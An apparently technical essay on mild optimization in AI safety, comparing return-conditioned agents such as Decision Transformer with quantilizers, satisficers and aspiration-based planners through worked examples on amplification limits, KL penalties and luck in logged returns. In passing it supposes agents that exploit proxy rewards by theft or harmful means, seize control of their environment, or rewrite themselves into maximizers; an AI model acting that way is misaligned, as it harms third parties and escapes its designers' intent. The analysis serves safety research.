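# Asking an agent for a moderate return: return conditioning compared with quantilizers, satisficers and aspiration-based planners

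## What it means to ask an agent for a moderate return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with agents, which are programs that act and learn from the rewards they receive. Most of it aims for the highest total reward an agent can get. In return conditioning, the designer instead trains a model on recorded behaviour, together with the total reward each recording earned, and the user then tells the model what total to get. Asking for a moderate total looks like an easy way to get an agent that does enough and then stops, which AI safety researchers have also tried to build in several other ways.

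### Episodes, returns and policies

Suppose a household uses a software agent to buy its apples. The agent can compare prices, place orders or send somebody to the market, and it starts afresh every Monday. Each week is an *episode*, a stretch of interaction between an agent and its surroundings with a definite start and end. The designer gives the agent one point of reward for every apple that reaches the kitchen. The *return* is the total reward over one episode, so a week in which ten apples arrive has a return of 10. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action in any situation. The rule may involve chance, such as sending somebody to the market with probability 0.7 and ordering online with probability 0.3.

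Suppose the designer also has a log of 1,000 weeks in which people did the shopping. This is the *reference behaviour*: the recorded behaviour the agent learns from, seen as a probability distribution over whole episodes. A kind of week that fills 50 of the 1,000 entries has probability 0.05. In 100 of the weeks the shopper brought home exactly ten apples. Two of those hundred shoppers got their ten by stripping a neighbour's tree at night, and nobody else in the log did anything of the sort. (The numbers are invented.)

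### Why not simply maximize

An agent whose return is the number of apples in the kitchen, and which maximizes that return, has no reason to stop at ten apples, or at a thousand. It spends the grocery money, then the savings, and strips the neighbour's tree and every shop in town. The agent is doing what the designer asked, but the household wanted something more like fresh fruit at a sensible price and to stay on good terms with the neighbour. The apple count is a *proxy return*, a return that only approximates what the designer wants, and the lost savings and stripped tree are *hidden costs*, harms that the return does not measure. In ordinary weeks the proxy works well enough, since a week with eight apples is usually better than a week with none. The link between the count and what people care about tends to break at extreme counts, which a maximizer tries to reach.

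Jessica Taylor's example of the same failure is an agent that tries to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. It appears in *New paper*, a post announcing one of her papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. Sam Marks gives a gentler example in *safety considerations for online generative modeling*. If you adjust a picture until an image classifier's "cat" score is as high as possible, you get a mess of whiskers, ears and fur that looks nothing like a cat.

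The desired alternative is *mild optimization*, which means pursuing a goal well enough without using extreme means. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints the car and stops, without trying to make tiny further improvements to its score. Mildness differs from having little impact, because an agent that minimizes its side effects is still optimizing something to an extreme.

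Capping an agent's score is not enough to make the agent moderate. Suppose it gets one point if at least ten apples are in the kitchen on Sunday, and nothing extra for more apples. Arbital shows why this fails. The world is uncertain, so the agent still ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, and some further effort can always make success a little more certain. The agent therefore orders from six shops in case five fail to deliver, then hires a guard to protect the apples. Its behaviour also depends on how it chooses among plans, and the main designs differ in how they make that choice.

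### Four designs

The *return-conditioned policy* goes back to Schmidhuber (2019), who proposed in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* feeding rewards into the agent as commands, whereas the usual methods predict them. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) developed a working algorithm for this idea in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. The policy is based on the probability of each action, given the present situation and that the episode went on to earn a return of R. With a small log of episodes, one can find this probability by counting.

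*P*(action | situation, R) = (episodes that passed through the situation, took the action and earned R) ÷ (episodes that passed through the situation and earned R)

Suppose 70 of the hundred ten-apple weeks began with a walk to the market, 28 with an online order and 2 with a sack and a ladder. Given a *commanded return* of 10 on Monday, the policy walks to the market with probability 0.70, orders online with probability 0.28 and fetches the ladder with probability 0.02. Once four apples have arrived, the commanded return drops to six, and the policy acts as people did from that point when they went on to get six more. Srivastava and colleagues also give the policy a time limit, which the apple example doesn't need because every week has the same length.

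Counting fails when the log contains no example of the current situation, so in practice a neural network learns the probabilities and estimates the missing ones. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It turned each episode into a sequence of situations, actions and returns still to come, and trained the network to predict the next action. Chen, Lu and colleagues, like Srivastava and colleagues before them, mostly wanted high scores, and asking for a moderate score for the sake of safety was not part of the original motivation.

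Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) starts from a distribution of actions that the designer trusts, such as the actions people take, weighted by how often they take them. It ranks these by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one at random in proportion to its weight. With q set to a tenth and the shopping log as the trusted distribution, it picks from the most productive tenth of the ways people shopped, which are the big weeks, perhaps with a crate for a birthday party. This target is high, and it is moderate only in the sense that people actually shopped that way. A designer who wants ten apples has to change the score, for example by taking off points for every apple above or below ten. In return, the expected harm with q at a tenth is at most ten times that of the trusted distribution.

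The *satisficer* is much older and comes from the study of human decisions. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of “satisficing” (1933‐1947)*, dates its first appearance to *Administrative Behavior*, the 1947 book in which Herbert Simon corrected the economists' picture of choice as maximizing. In a 1956 article, Simon wrote that organisms adapt well enough to "satisfice" but do not, in general, optimize. Simon's decision-maker has limited information and ability to calculate. It considers options one at a time and stops at the first that meets its *aspiration level*, the standard it has set for a good enough result.

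In AI safety, "satisficer" has come to mean an agent that accepts any option whose expected score reaches a set level. This definition leaves out the search in Simon's version. If the goal is ten apples, buying them at the market qualifies, but so does buying the orchard. Simon's shopper would rarely get as far as considering the orchard, whereas a program that can survey every option at once may pick it as readily as the market, because the rule doesn't rank one above the other. Arbital adds that a satisficer able to rewrite itself might well become a maximizer, because that is also a way to reach the required level.

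The *aspiration-based planner* is the newest of the four. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) describes an agent that has a model of its environment and tracks several quantities without maximizing any of them. The user names a set of acceptable totals, and the agent works out how to act so that its expected totals fall inside the set. In the paper's example, the user asks for ten oranges or apples, in any mixture, for at most one euro each. The request covers price as well as number, so the agent has to take overspending into account. But stealing the fruit from a neighbour would also satisfy both conditions. Unlike the quantilizer and the return-conditioned policy, the planner needs no record of how people behave. It does need an accurate model of what its actions lead to, which is harder to get for many real tasks.

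### Aiming at ten apples, or resembling the people who got ten

Dima and colleagues describe the goal of a Decision Transformer as making the expected return equal a chosen value. This is a fair description of what users hope for but a misleading one of what training does, and the difference matters a good deal for safety.

Marks met the same misunderstanding in the discussion of online decision transformers, which keep learning from their own episodes. A commenter worried that such an agent might seize control of its environment to get exactly the requested score, since ordinary play could score too high or too low. Marks answered that the commenter was describing a different kind of agent, one that tries to maximize its probability of getting reward R. An online decision transformer conditioned on R instead "tries to behave similarly to past episodes which got reward R".

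The apple example shows how much these differ. Suppose the market sometimes runs out, so that a trip there yields exactly ten apples nine times in ten, while the neighbour's tree always yields ten. An agent that maximizes its chance of a return of exactly 10 robs the tree every week. The return-conditioned policy robs it in two weeks out of a hundred, because two of the hundred ten-apple weeks in the log were robberies. If the log came from a rougher neighbourhood, where 60 of the hundred ten-apple weeks were robberies, the first agent would still rob the tree every week, but the return-conditioned policy would now rob it in 60 weeks out of a hundred, given the same request.

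Because of how it is trained, an agent asked for a moderate return copies whatever behaviour earned that return, whether or not the behaviour is itself moderate. The commanded return picks out a *slice* of the reference behaviour, the episodes that meet the request, and the policy imitates those episodes. The slice makes up a share p of all episodes (here 100 in 1,000, so p = 0.1). Schmidhuber describes the effect in a harmless case. If past episodes passed an obstacle on the left as often as on the right, with equal success either way, the model may learn to go left half the time.

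Some experimental support comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained plain imitators on only the top 10, 25 or 40 percent of the data, ranked by episode return. In most environments the Decision Transformer, trained on all the data, scored about as well as the best of these imitators, and they concluded that it can focus on a particular subset. This result is only suggestive, because two agents can earn similar scores while behaving quite differently.

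Marks sees the copying as the attraction. People who record themselves doing a task avoid many things that no reward function covers. If nobody in the data ever knocks over a vase, a model of that data is unlikely to knock one over, whatever the effect on the score. I think this is right as far as it goes, but it means that avoiding such side effects depends on how the people in the data behaved rather than on the return requested.

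It also assumes that the network reproduces the slice faithfully. The gap between the trained model and the exact conditional distribution is the *learning error*, and Marks concedes that it could take a strange form. A network might, for instance, approximate human play by planning three moves ahead in a human-like model of the world, and then do something unforeseen when its inputs change. The commenter's agent that aims at R could arise in this way, inside a model trained only to imitate.

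### What a guarantee would have to contain

The commenter also complained that, for safety, "probably" isn't much of a property. That is fair, and it helps to be definite about what would be better. People shopping for apples sometimes do harm, so a promise of no harm at all is out of reach for an agent that learns from them. A useful guarantee compares the agent with the reference behaviour. One version puts a limit k on how much more likely any episode can become:

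*P*(episode under the agent) ≤ k × *P*(episode under the reference behaviour)

The *amplification factor* is the ratio of the two probabilities. In the original log, people raided the tree in 2 weeks out of 1,000. The policy that copies the ten-apple slice raids it in 2 weeks out of 100, so the request makes a raid ten times more likely. When the policy reproduces the slice exactly, the factor cannot exceed 1/p, which is also ten here, and anything that never happens in the reference behaviour keeps a probability of zero.

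A designer may care less about single acts than about the total damage, and would then want a ceiling on expected harm. Expected harm is the sum over episodes of probability times harm, so if harm is never negative, the limit on amplification keeps the agent's expected harm to at most k times that of the people in the log. No such k exists for a maximizer, which can put all its probability on something nobody has ever done. The satisficer's rule doesn't set a ceiling either. Dima and colleagues prove that their planner's expected totals land in the requested set, but they leave harm that is missing from those totals to additional safety criteria, which they call heuristic.

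Even when k is finite, the guarantee is only as good as the behaviour k multiplies. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post about building quantilizers out of models that imitate people, points out that the guarantee disappears if the hidden cost of an action has no upper bound. The post itself requires a trusted distribution that one could sample many times without ever getting a bad output. The apple log doesn't meet this requirement, because it has two bad weeks in a thousand.

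## Choosing the request: an exact return, a minimum return or a percentile

A user who wants a moderate return can ask for "exactly 50", "at least 50" or "as good as the top half of the log". These requests pick out different slices of the reference behaviour, and the size of the slice limits how far the agent can move away from that behaviour.

### From a request to a slice

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a whole episode, given that its return met the request.

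*P*(episode | request met) = *P*(request met | episode) × *P*(episode) ÷ *P*(request met)

A complete episode fixes its own return, so *P*(request met | episode) is 1 for an episode that meets the request and 0 for any other. *P*(request met) is the share p. Conditioning therefore divides the probability of each episode in the slice by p, which gives the ceiling of 1/p, and sets the probability of every other episode to zero. The episodes in the slice keep their old proportions to one another.

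Conditioning on a return of at least g is quantilization. The episodes that reach g are the best fraction q of all episodes ranked by return, where q equals p. Conditioning draws from them in proportion to their reference probability, which is Taylor's method applied to whole episodes instead of actions. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves the matching upper bound for quantilizers, that no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as in the demonstrations.

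The same algebra applies to a request for a return of exactly g, but it selects different episodes. An exact request drops the episodes above g as well as those below it, whereas a quantilizer always keeps the highest-return episodes.

A real agent picks one action at a time, not a whole episode. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) write the agent's policy as the reference behaviour multiplied by a correction.

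*P*(action | situation, request) = *P*(action | situation) × *P*(request met | situation, action) ÷ *P*(request met | situation)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 episodes meet the request, so p = 0.02. A certain opening move starts 200 of the 1,000, and 10 of those 200 meet the request. Conditioning raises the move's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, a factor of 2.5. After the move, the chance of meeting the request is 10 in 200, so conditioning makes the rest of any successful episode 20 times as likely. The two factors multiply to 50, which is 1/p. This total stays the same however the increase is divided among the steps, provided the environment is deterministic. If the environment is stochastic, the agent can copy the actions in the successful episodes but can't reproduce the chance outcomes that helped them succeed.

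### A thousand logged episodes

An invented log records 1,000 episodes of a game. The player scored 20 or less in 200 of them, exactly 40 in 300, exactly 50 in 20, exactly 60 in 380 and exactly 100 in the other 100.

| Request | Matching episodes | Share p | Largest amplification factor, 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 | 20 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Exactly 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Between 50 and 60 | 400 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
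| At least 50 | 500 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Between 40 and 60 | 700 | 0.70 | 1.43 |

The average return in this log is just under 50, counting the lowest group as 20, so a user who asks for exactly 50 is asking for average performance. Yet this request distorts behavior more than any other in the table. If one of the 20 players who scored 50 did so by a dangerous trick, the agent will repeat the trick one time in twenty, compared with one time in a thousand among the players. Asking for 100, the best score on record, distorts one-fifth as much. The factor depends on how common the requested return is in the data, so a modest request can distort more than an ambitious one.

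A request for exactly 80 is worse still. It lies between two common scores, but nobody in the log got it, so p is zero and the conditional distribution doesn't exist. A neural network will still produce actions for that request, but they don't correspond to any slice of the log, and their amplification has no upper bound.

The band from 40 to 60 gives an average return of 51, about what the user who asked for "exactly 50" wanted, with a factor of 1.43. However, almost every episode returns either 40 or 60, which matters only if the user needs 50 each time.

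The choice between a minimum and a band is less clear-cut. "At least 50" keeps the hundred top episodes, while "between 50 and 60" removes them and raises the factor on the remaining episodes from 2 to 2.5. Suppose five episodes contain something harmful. If all five are among the top scores, the minimum produces harm in 1 percent of episodes, up from 0.5, and the band produces none. If all five scored 60, the minimum again produces harm in 1 percent of episodes, and the band in 1.25 percent. A designer who suspects that the highest scores come from cheating has a good reason to cut off the top. Otherwise, the minimum gets more return for the same distortion. According to MIRI's report on Taylor's paper, quantilization is optimal among strategies that limit expected cost in this way. If no episode's factor can exceed 2, doubling the best half of the log and dropping the rest gives the highest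 average return, which here is 67.6.

### Fixed, percentile or exponential

Marks lists three ways to tell a generative model (one that learns to produce more of what it saw in training) to get a good reward.

- **A fixed reward.** The designer names a number they would be happy with, such as 100, and keeps it there. Marks says this looks a lot like a satisficer.
- **A percentile.** The designer asks for, say, the 95th percentile of the rewards seen so far. Marks calls this an implementation of a quantilizer and prefers it to the others.
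- **An exponential bias.** The model samples from the data but favours high rewards, with weights proportional to exp(reward). Marks finds this much more like an optimizer, and is nervous about it.

The label "satisficer" describes what the designer wants better than what the agent does, because a satisficer's amplification has no limit, while that of an agent with a fixed commanded return is at most 1/p. With a fixed log, a fixed minimum and a percentile are two ways of stating the same request, so "at least 50" and "the top half" select the same 500 episodes. They stop being equivalent when the log changes, for instance because the agent's own episodes are added to it.

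A percentile request can specify an exact return or a minimum. In Marks's list, the model conditions on getting the reward at the 95th percentile, which is an exact request. In a comment under *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, he describes conditioning on a reward in the top 5 percent, which is a true quantilizer. If all 1,000 episodes in a log have different returns, the exact request matches one episode and makes it 1,000 times more likely, while the top-5-percent request makes each matching episode 20 times more likely. Ties can lower both factors. In the example log, 100 episodes share the 95th-percentile score of 100, so both requests make matching episodes 10 times more likely.

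A percentile has the advantage of adjusting to the task, whereas a fixed target of 60 may be routine in one task and unheard of in another. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 41 Atari games and used a single rule for favouring high returns in all of them. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) replaces that rule with one calculated from each game's data, because the range of returns differs so much between games. In TimePilot, for example, the highest return is far below the top of the common scale.

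### Why exponential weighting acts like a maximizer

Lee and colleagues used a version of Marks's exponential bias. Their data ranged from beginner to expert play and they wanted expert play, so at every step the model first drew a target return, with extra weight on high returns, and then drew an action conditioned on that target. They set the strength to 10 over a return range of −20 to 100, which makes the extra weight proportional to e^(R/12), where R is the target return.

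Applying that weight once per episode to the example log gives the hundred top episodes 86 percent of the probability, 8.6 times their share of the log. This increase is no larger than the one from asking for exactly 100. But if the player in one of those hundred episodes had found a bug and scored 200, asking for "at least 100" would produce the bug in one episode out of a hundred, 10 times its rate in the log. Exponential weighting would produce it in 97 percent of episodes, about 970 times its rate in the log.

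The reason is that exponential weighting is the exact solution to a maximization problem. Let β be the number that divides the return in the exponent (12 here). The weighted policy is the one that maximizes

expected return − β × (average logarithm of the amplification factor)

where the average runs over the episodes the new policy produces. That average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the result for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves it for whole episodes. The proof is short. Write *P* for the reference behaviour, and *P*\* for the weighted version, so that *P*\*(episode) = *P*(episode) × e^(R/β) ÷ Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R = β log(*P*\*/*P*) + β log Z. Put this in place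 of the return in the objective, and for any policy π the objective becomes

β log Z − β × (KL divergence of π from *P*\*)

The first term is a constant. The second is zero when π equals *P*\* and negative otherwise, so *P*\* is the best policy.

In the example, the penalty for making one episode 1,000 times as likely is 12 × log 1,000, or about 83 points. The bug scores 200, which leaves 117. Spreading the probability over the other 99 top episodes scores 100 with a penalty of 28, which leaves 72, so the bug is clearly the better choice. Each further tenfold step in rarity adds only another 28 points to the penalty, and a high enough score can outweigh any rarity. Unlike an ordinary maximizer, the penalized maximizer never produces episodes that have zero probability in the reference behaviour. But there is no useful limit on how much more likely it can make an episode that has happened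 even once.

Conditioning on a slice has no such exchange rate, because an episode far above the threshold gets the same factor as one that just reaches it. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, makes a related comparison for a single decision. Conditioning on success is equivalent to maximizing improvement under a limit on the chi-squared divergence, which penalizes the square of the amplification, whereas KL penalizes its logarithm. If an action has probability δ in the data and the limit is held fixed, the new policy can raise that probability to the order of 1/log(1/δ) under a KL limit, but only to the order of √δ under a chi-squared limit. For a one-in-a-million action, that is roughly 0.07 against 0.001, ignoring constants.

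### Ranking outcomes and ranking expectations

Threshold conditioning matches quantilization except in what it ranks. Taylor's quantilizer ranks actions by their *expected* score, the average over everything that might happen after them, whereas return conditioning ranks episodes by the score they happened to get.

Suppose the reference behaviour splits evenly between two actions. The safe action always scores 60, and the gamble scores 100 three times in ten and 0 otherwise, for an average of 30. Taylor's quantilizer with q at one half ranks the safe action first and always takes it. A policy conditioned on "at least 100" always gambles, because only the gamble can score 100. If the request is "at least 60", the policy gambles 23 percent of the time.

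Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, found the same effect in a search method that scores a batch of candidate solutions, keeps the top percentage and repeats. When the scores are noisy, this improves a quantile of the score and not its average. Work on quantilizers often leaves out this distinction. Carey's quantilizers for video games are imitators trained on the highest-scoring recorded episodes, so they rank by outcome. With either ranking, an episode in the top slice becomes at most 1/p times as likely. But ranking by outcome doesn't ensure that the copied actions are good on average, and how much this matters depends on how much luck affected the recorded scores.

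### How wide to make the band

An exact request is often impossible. If returns are continuous, such as distances or amounts of money, the chance of any exact value is zero. *P*(request met) then becomes a probability density, as in *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and 1/p no longer gives a limit. In practice, nearby returns are always grouped together in some way. Lee and colleagues rounded returns to whole numbers, so each of their exact requests covered a band one point wide. A network that takes the return as a decimal number blurs nearby returns together by an amount that nobody chose. It is better to choose the width of the band deliberately.

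The designer can set the width of the band by deciding on the largest amplification factor k they can accept, then widening the band around the target until it holds at least 1/k of the episodes. For k = 3 in the example log, that means at least 334 episodes. The band from 45 to 55 has only 20 and the band from 40 to 50 has 320, so neither has enough. The bands from 50 to 60 and from 40 to 60 both do, and the choice between them depends on whether a score of 40 is acceptable.

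Narrow bands are also harder to learn. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the return that an imperfectly trained policy loses compared with the exact one. The bound grows in proportion to 1/α, where α is a lower limit on the probability, from every situation, that the reference behaviour goes on to earn the commanded return. A rare request therefore raises the amplification factor, and the trained policy may also be a poor copy of the reference behaviour that earns the requested return.

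Their condition has to hold for every starting situation, so the designer should count episodes separately for each one. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 episodes began from a difficult position, and only 2 of those reached 50. The factor for "at least 50" is 2 over the whole log but 50 from the difficult position. A band that is wide enough on average can therefore be far too narrow for the starts where people rarely do well.

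A network trained on exact returns can handle a request for a band or a minimum if a program draws a qualifying return as the target for each episode, in the proportions found in the log. For "at least 50", the program would ask for 50 in 4 percent of episodes, 60 in 76 percent and 100 in 20 percent. If it drew the three targets with equal chances, each 50-point episode would become about 17 times as likely as in the log, instead of the intended 2 times.

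The other way is to train on minimum requests directly. Schmidhuber proposed an extra input that switches the command from "so much" to "more than so much", with training labels set at a half, three quarters or seven eighths of what each episode earned. Applied literally to the example log, this would attach the label "more than 50" only to episodes that scored 100, because 50 is half of 100 but isn't any of those fractions of 60. The network would then learn that request from a much narrower set of episodes than the user had in mind. Labelling each episode with every threshold it meets from a fixed list avoids this, and the 500 episodes that reach 50 then count equally.

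## Checking how the episodes in the data earned that return

Episodes with the same return can earn it in very different ways. One shopper comes home with ten apples because she buys ten every week. Another bets her grocery money on a horse, wins, and buys ten apples with the winnings. A policy that imitates both shoppers will sometimes place the bet, but it can't control whether the horse wins. So before relying on a commanded return, a designer needs to know how many of the episodes with that return earned it by luck.

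### A sure point and a bad bet

Call any consistent way of acting a *strategy*. Bayes' rule gives each strategy's share of the episodes that met the request.

*P*(strategy | request met) = *P*(strategy) × *P*(request met | strategy) ÷ *P*(request met)

This formula depends on how common the strategy was and how often it earned the requested return, not on the strategy's average return.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a small gambling game to show how this affects a request for a moderate return. The agent makes one choice among two bets and a sure payment. The logged data contains each choice equally often.

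| Action | Payoff | Average | Chance of exactly 1 | Share after asking for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | 5 or −15, even odds | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Second bet | 1 or −6, even odds | −2.5 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Sure payment | always 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

Asking for 1 looks cautious. It is well below the best payoff, and the sure payment delivers it every time. But half of the people who took the second bet also got 1, so they make up a third of the slice, and the policy takes that bet one time in three. Its average return is

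1/3 × (−2.5) + 2/3 × 1 = −0.17

and it loses 6 in one episode out of six. Nobody in the slice lost anything, because the slice holds only the winning half of the bets. More data would not help, since the policy already copies the actions in the slice perfectly. (An aspiration-based planner that knew the odds would have to take the sure payment, the only choice that averages 1.)

The request for 1 still does better than plain imitation, which averages −2.17 in this game. A request for 5 does worse. Only the first bet can pay 5, so the policy always takes it and averages −5.

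Russo proves that conditioning on a success never lowers the chance of that success. In the gambling game, for example, the chance of earning exactly 1 rises from 1/2 in the log to 5/6. But the guarantee doesn't limit how much the agent loses when it misses the requested return, and in this game each miss loses 6.

The mix of strategies in the log matters as much as the payoffs. If people had taken the second bet nine times in ten and the sure payment otherwise, the same request for 1 would make the policy bet 82 percent of the time, and its average would drop to −1.86. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the difference in the odds of winning is exactly offset by how often people chose each option. One slot machine pays out 90 percent of the time, but people played it only 100 times in 1,000. The other pays out 10 percent of the time, and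 people played it the other 900 times. Each machine produces about 90 wins, so a policy conditioned on winning chooses them equally often and wins half the time, though it could win 90 percent of the time by always choosing the first. Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 plays at several settings of the odds. At every setting, return conditioning chose the two machines equally often, and so did an imitator trained only on the winning plays.

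### Steady and erratic strategies

Real strategies rarely have just two outcomes. Suppose half of the episodes in a log come from a steady strategy and half from an erratic one, and the agent keeps to whichever strategy it starts with. Returns are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 for the steady strategy, and a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 30 for the erratic one. If returns are rounded to whole numbers, 8 percent of steady episodes and 0.8 percent of erratic ones return 50. An agent asked for exactly 50 therefore chooses the steady strategy about ten times as often as the erratic one.

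| Request | Steady episodes that meet it | Erratic episodes that meet it | Steady share of the slice | Agent's average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 20 | almost none | 1.3% | 0% | 20 |
| Exactly 50 | 8% | 0.8% | 91% | 47 |
| Exactly 80 | almost none | 0.2% | 0% | 20 |
| Between 40 and 60 | 95% | 16% | 86% | 46 |
| At least 20 | almost all | 50% | 67% | 40 |
| At least 50 | 50% | 16% | 76% | 43 |
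| At least 80 | almost none | 2.3% | 0% | 20 |

A request for 80 predictably goes wrong because only the erratic strategy ever scores that high. The agent that copies it averages 20, which is worse than the log's average of 35. A request for 20 goes wrong in the same way. The steady strategy almost never scores that low, so almost all the episodes that did came from the erratic strategy. A user who asks for 20 hoping for a quiet, unambitious agent gets the most volatile behaviour in the data.

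This failure is easy to miss, because the agent's average return is exactly the 20 the user asked for. But only about 13 percent of its episodes come within 5 points of 20, and a quarter end below zero.

In this log, requests for an exact return between about 40 and 62 select mostly the steady strategy, and requests for any other return select mostly the erratic one. A moderate request is safe from luck only if it asks for a return that steady strategies earn, which may not be in the middle of the range. In another example from Yang and colleagues, one action returns 100 with a probability of 1 percent and another always returns 10. A moderate request works there, because an agent asked for 10 takes the action that always returns it. An agent asked for 100 takes the other action and averages 1.

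Even a well-chosen request works well only if the steady strategy is reasonably common in the data. If the erratic strategy produced nine-tenths of the logged episodes, an agent asked for a return of exactly 50 would use the steady strategy only 52 percent of the time and would average 36.

The table also shows that neither a band nor a minimum is always better. "At least 20" avoids the trouble with "exactly 20" because it includes the steady episodes. "At least 50" does worse than "between 40 and 60" because it drops the lower half of the steady episodes and keeps the erratic strategy's lucky runs.

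### Good play cut short

A moderate return can also come from an episode that was going well until something went wrong. Suppose couriers earn one point per parcel, and the data contains 1,000 shifts. Fast couriers worked 900 of them and normally deliver 100 parcels, but in one shift out of ten they crash after delivering 50. A slow courier worked the other 100 and always delivers 50. A request for a return of exactly 50 matches 190 shifts, and 90 of them, or 47 percent, ended in a crash.

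The agent's behavior depends on what caused the crashes in those 90 shifts. If the couriers crashed because they ran a red light, the slice includes running the light, and the policy copies it. Crashes then rise from 9 percent of shifts to 47 percent, an increase by the full amplification factor of 1/p.

If the crashes were pure bad luck, such as a burst tyre, the policy has no action that reliably reproduces them. It drives fast in 47 percent of shifts and crashes in about a tenth of those. In the other fast shifts, it reaches 50 parcels with half the day left, and its commanded return for the remaining time is zero. The only fast couriers in the log who earned nothing after that point were those whose tyres were about to burst, and they drove normally until the burst. So the policy keeps driving, overshoots the target, and then receives a negative commanded return that matches nothing in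 the log.

Neither outcome is what the user meant by "deliver about 50 parcels". If the log records why each episode ended, the designer can remove the accidents before training. The designer can't tell a crash from a slow day by the return alone.

### What experiments have found

Paster and colleagues compared the return they requested from return-conditioned agents with what the agents achieved in the gambling game, in Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and in 2048, a puzzle in which new tiles appear by chance. The agents consistently fell short. Like Yang and colleagues, Paster and colleagues propose conditioning the policy on something that chance can't affect, such as the average return of a group of similar episodes. The agent trained this way tracked its targets much more closely and came near the maximum score on all three tasks, ahead of conservative Q-learning,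 a strong method that estimates how good each action is on average.

Most earlier tests could not have revealed the problem. Paster and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks, simulated walking robots and Atari games, are deterministic or nearly deterministic, so an agent can succeed by repeating a sequence of actions that worked before. Good results on them are weak evidence of how an agent will do in driving or conversation, where the same action can have many outcomes.

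Yang and colleagues varied both the amount of chance and the quality of the data in FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses ice and sometimes slides sideways. They collected 100 episodes from a trained player and mixed in random moves. With 30 percent random moves, the Decision Transformer did about as well as the repaired method. With 70 percent, it was hardly better than an imitator that ignored returns, while the repaired method still learned a reasonable policy. The Decision Transformer probably did worse because lucky slides account for a larger share of the successes when play is mostly poor. The repaired method also generally beat the Decision Transformer when they added noise to the simulated robots, by more on the harder tasks.

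This kind of luck arises only when the environment responds unpredictably. Russo gives the example of a language model writing text, where this luck is absent because each word is added to the words before it. But the grader may still score the finished text inconsistently, and a lucky grade causes the same problem as a lucky slide.

### Where a minimum stops helping

The gambling game shows that luck can spoil a request, but not how high the requested minimum can be before this happens. Russo works this out for return thresholds, which are requests for more than a given return.

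Russo compares them with a method that luck can't mislead. It scales returns to between 0 and 1 and labels each episode a success with a probability equal to its return, so an episode with a return of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of the label. An agent that imitates the labelled successes never has a lower average return than the log, because on average the chance of the label equals the return. Russo calls these labels faithful. A threshold is a cruder label because it counts every episode above it fully and ignores the rest.

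His illustration has 100 slot machines, each of which people played equally often. Ninety-nine pay 0.5 on average, mostly in amounts near 0 or 1. The last nearly always pays close to its average of 0.9. Plain imitation averages 0.504, and faithful labels raise this to 0.507. The gain is small because the best machine gets the label less than twice as often as each of the others.

The distributions in Russo's example imply that a threshold between about 0.41 and 0.945 beats faithful labels. The best thresholds, around 0.85, make the policy choose the good machine about 3 percent of the time, up from 1 percent in the log. Above about 0.97, the agent earns less on average than plain imitation, because the good machine rarely pays that much while the erratic ones often pay almost exactly 1.

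Russo's formula splits the effect into two parts.

gain from the threshold ÷ gain from faithful labels = discrimination × alignment

Both gains are improvements in the true average return. *Discrimination* measures how much the chance of success varies between actions, relative to its average, compared with the same variation under faithful labels. *Alignment* is the correlation, across actions, between how good an action is at passing the threshold and how good it is at earning return. The values below follow from his distributions.

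| Threshold | Discrimination | Alignment | Gain relative to faithful labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.85 | 3.1 | 0.84 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 5.7 | −0.18 | −1.0 |

The threshold of 0.99 separates the machines more sharply than any other in the table, but it selects for volatility. The agent loses about as much as it would have gained with faithful labels.

Asking for an exact return gives different results in this example. If the request is 0.9, the good machine's usual payoff, the policy chooses that machine about 5 percent of the time, which is better than with any threshold. If the request is 0.5, the average payoff of nearly every machine, the policy chooses the good machine only about once in 50,000 plays. The good machine almost never pays as little as 0.5, so the policy almost always chooses an erratic one.

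The cross-entropy method, which keeps the top percentage of its candidates, has the same flaw as a high threshold. Goschin and colleagues correct it with Proportional CE, a variant that again optimizes the average. In *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization*, Goschin, Littman and Ackley find the same difference in evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and vary their best candidates. When scores are noisy, copying candidates in proportion to their scores optimizes the average score, but keeping only those above a cutoff does not. Faithful labels correspond to proportional copying.

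### Checks to run on the data

The most direct check is to read episodes from the slice. The designer picks them at random, so that ordinary episodes are read as well as interesting ones, and judges whether the agent's choices explain each return. If lucky wins and accidents make up 5 percent of the slice, 59 random episodes have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. A sample of this size will probably miss anything much rarer.

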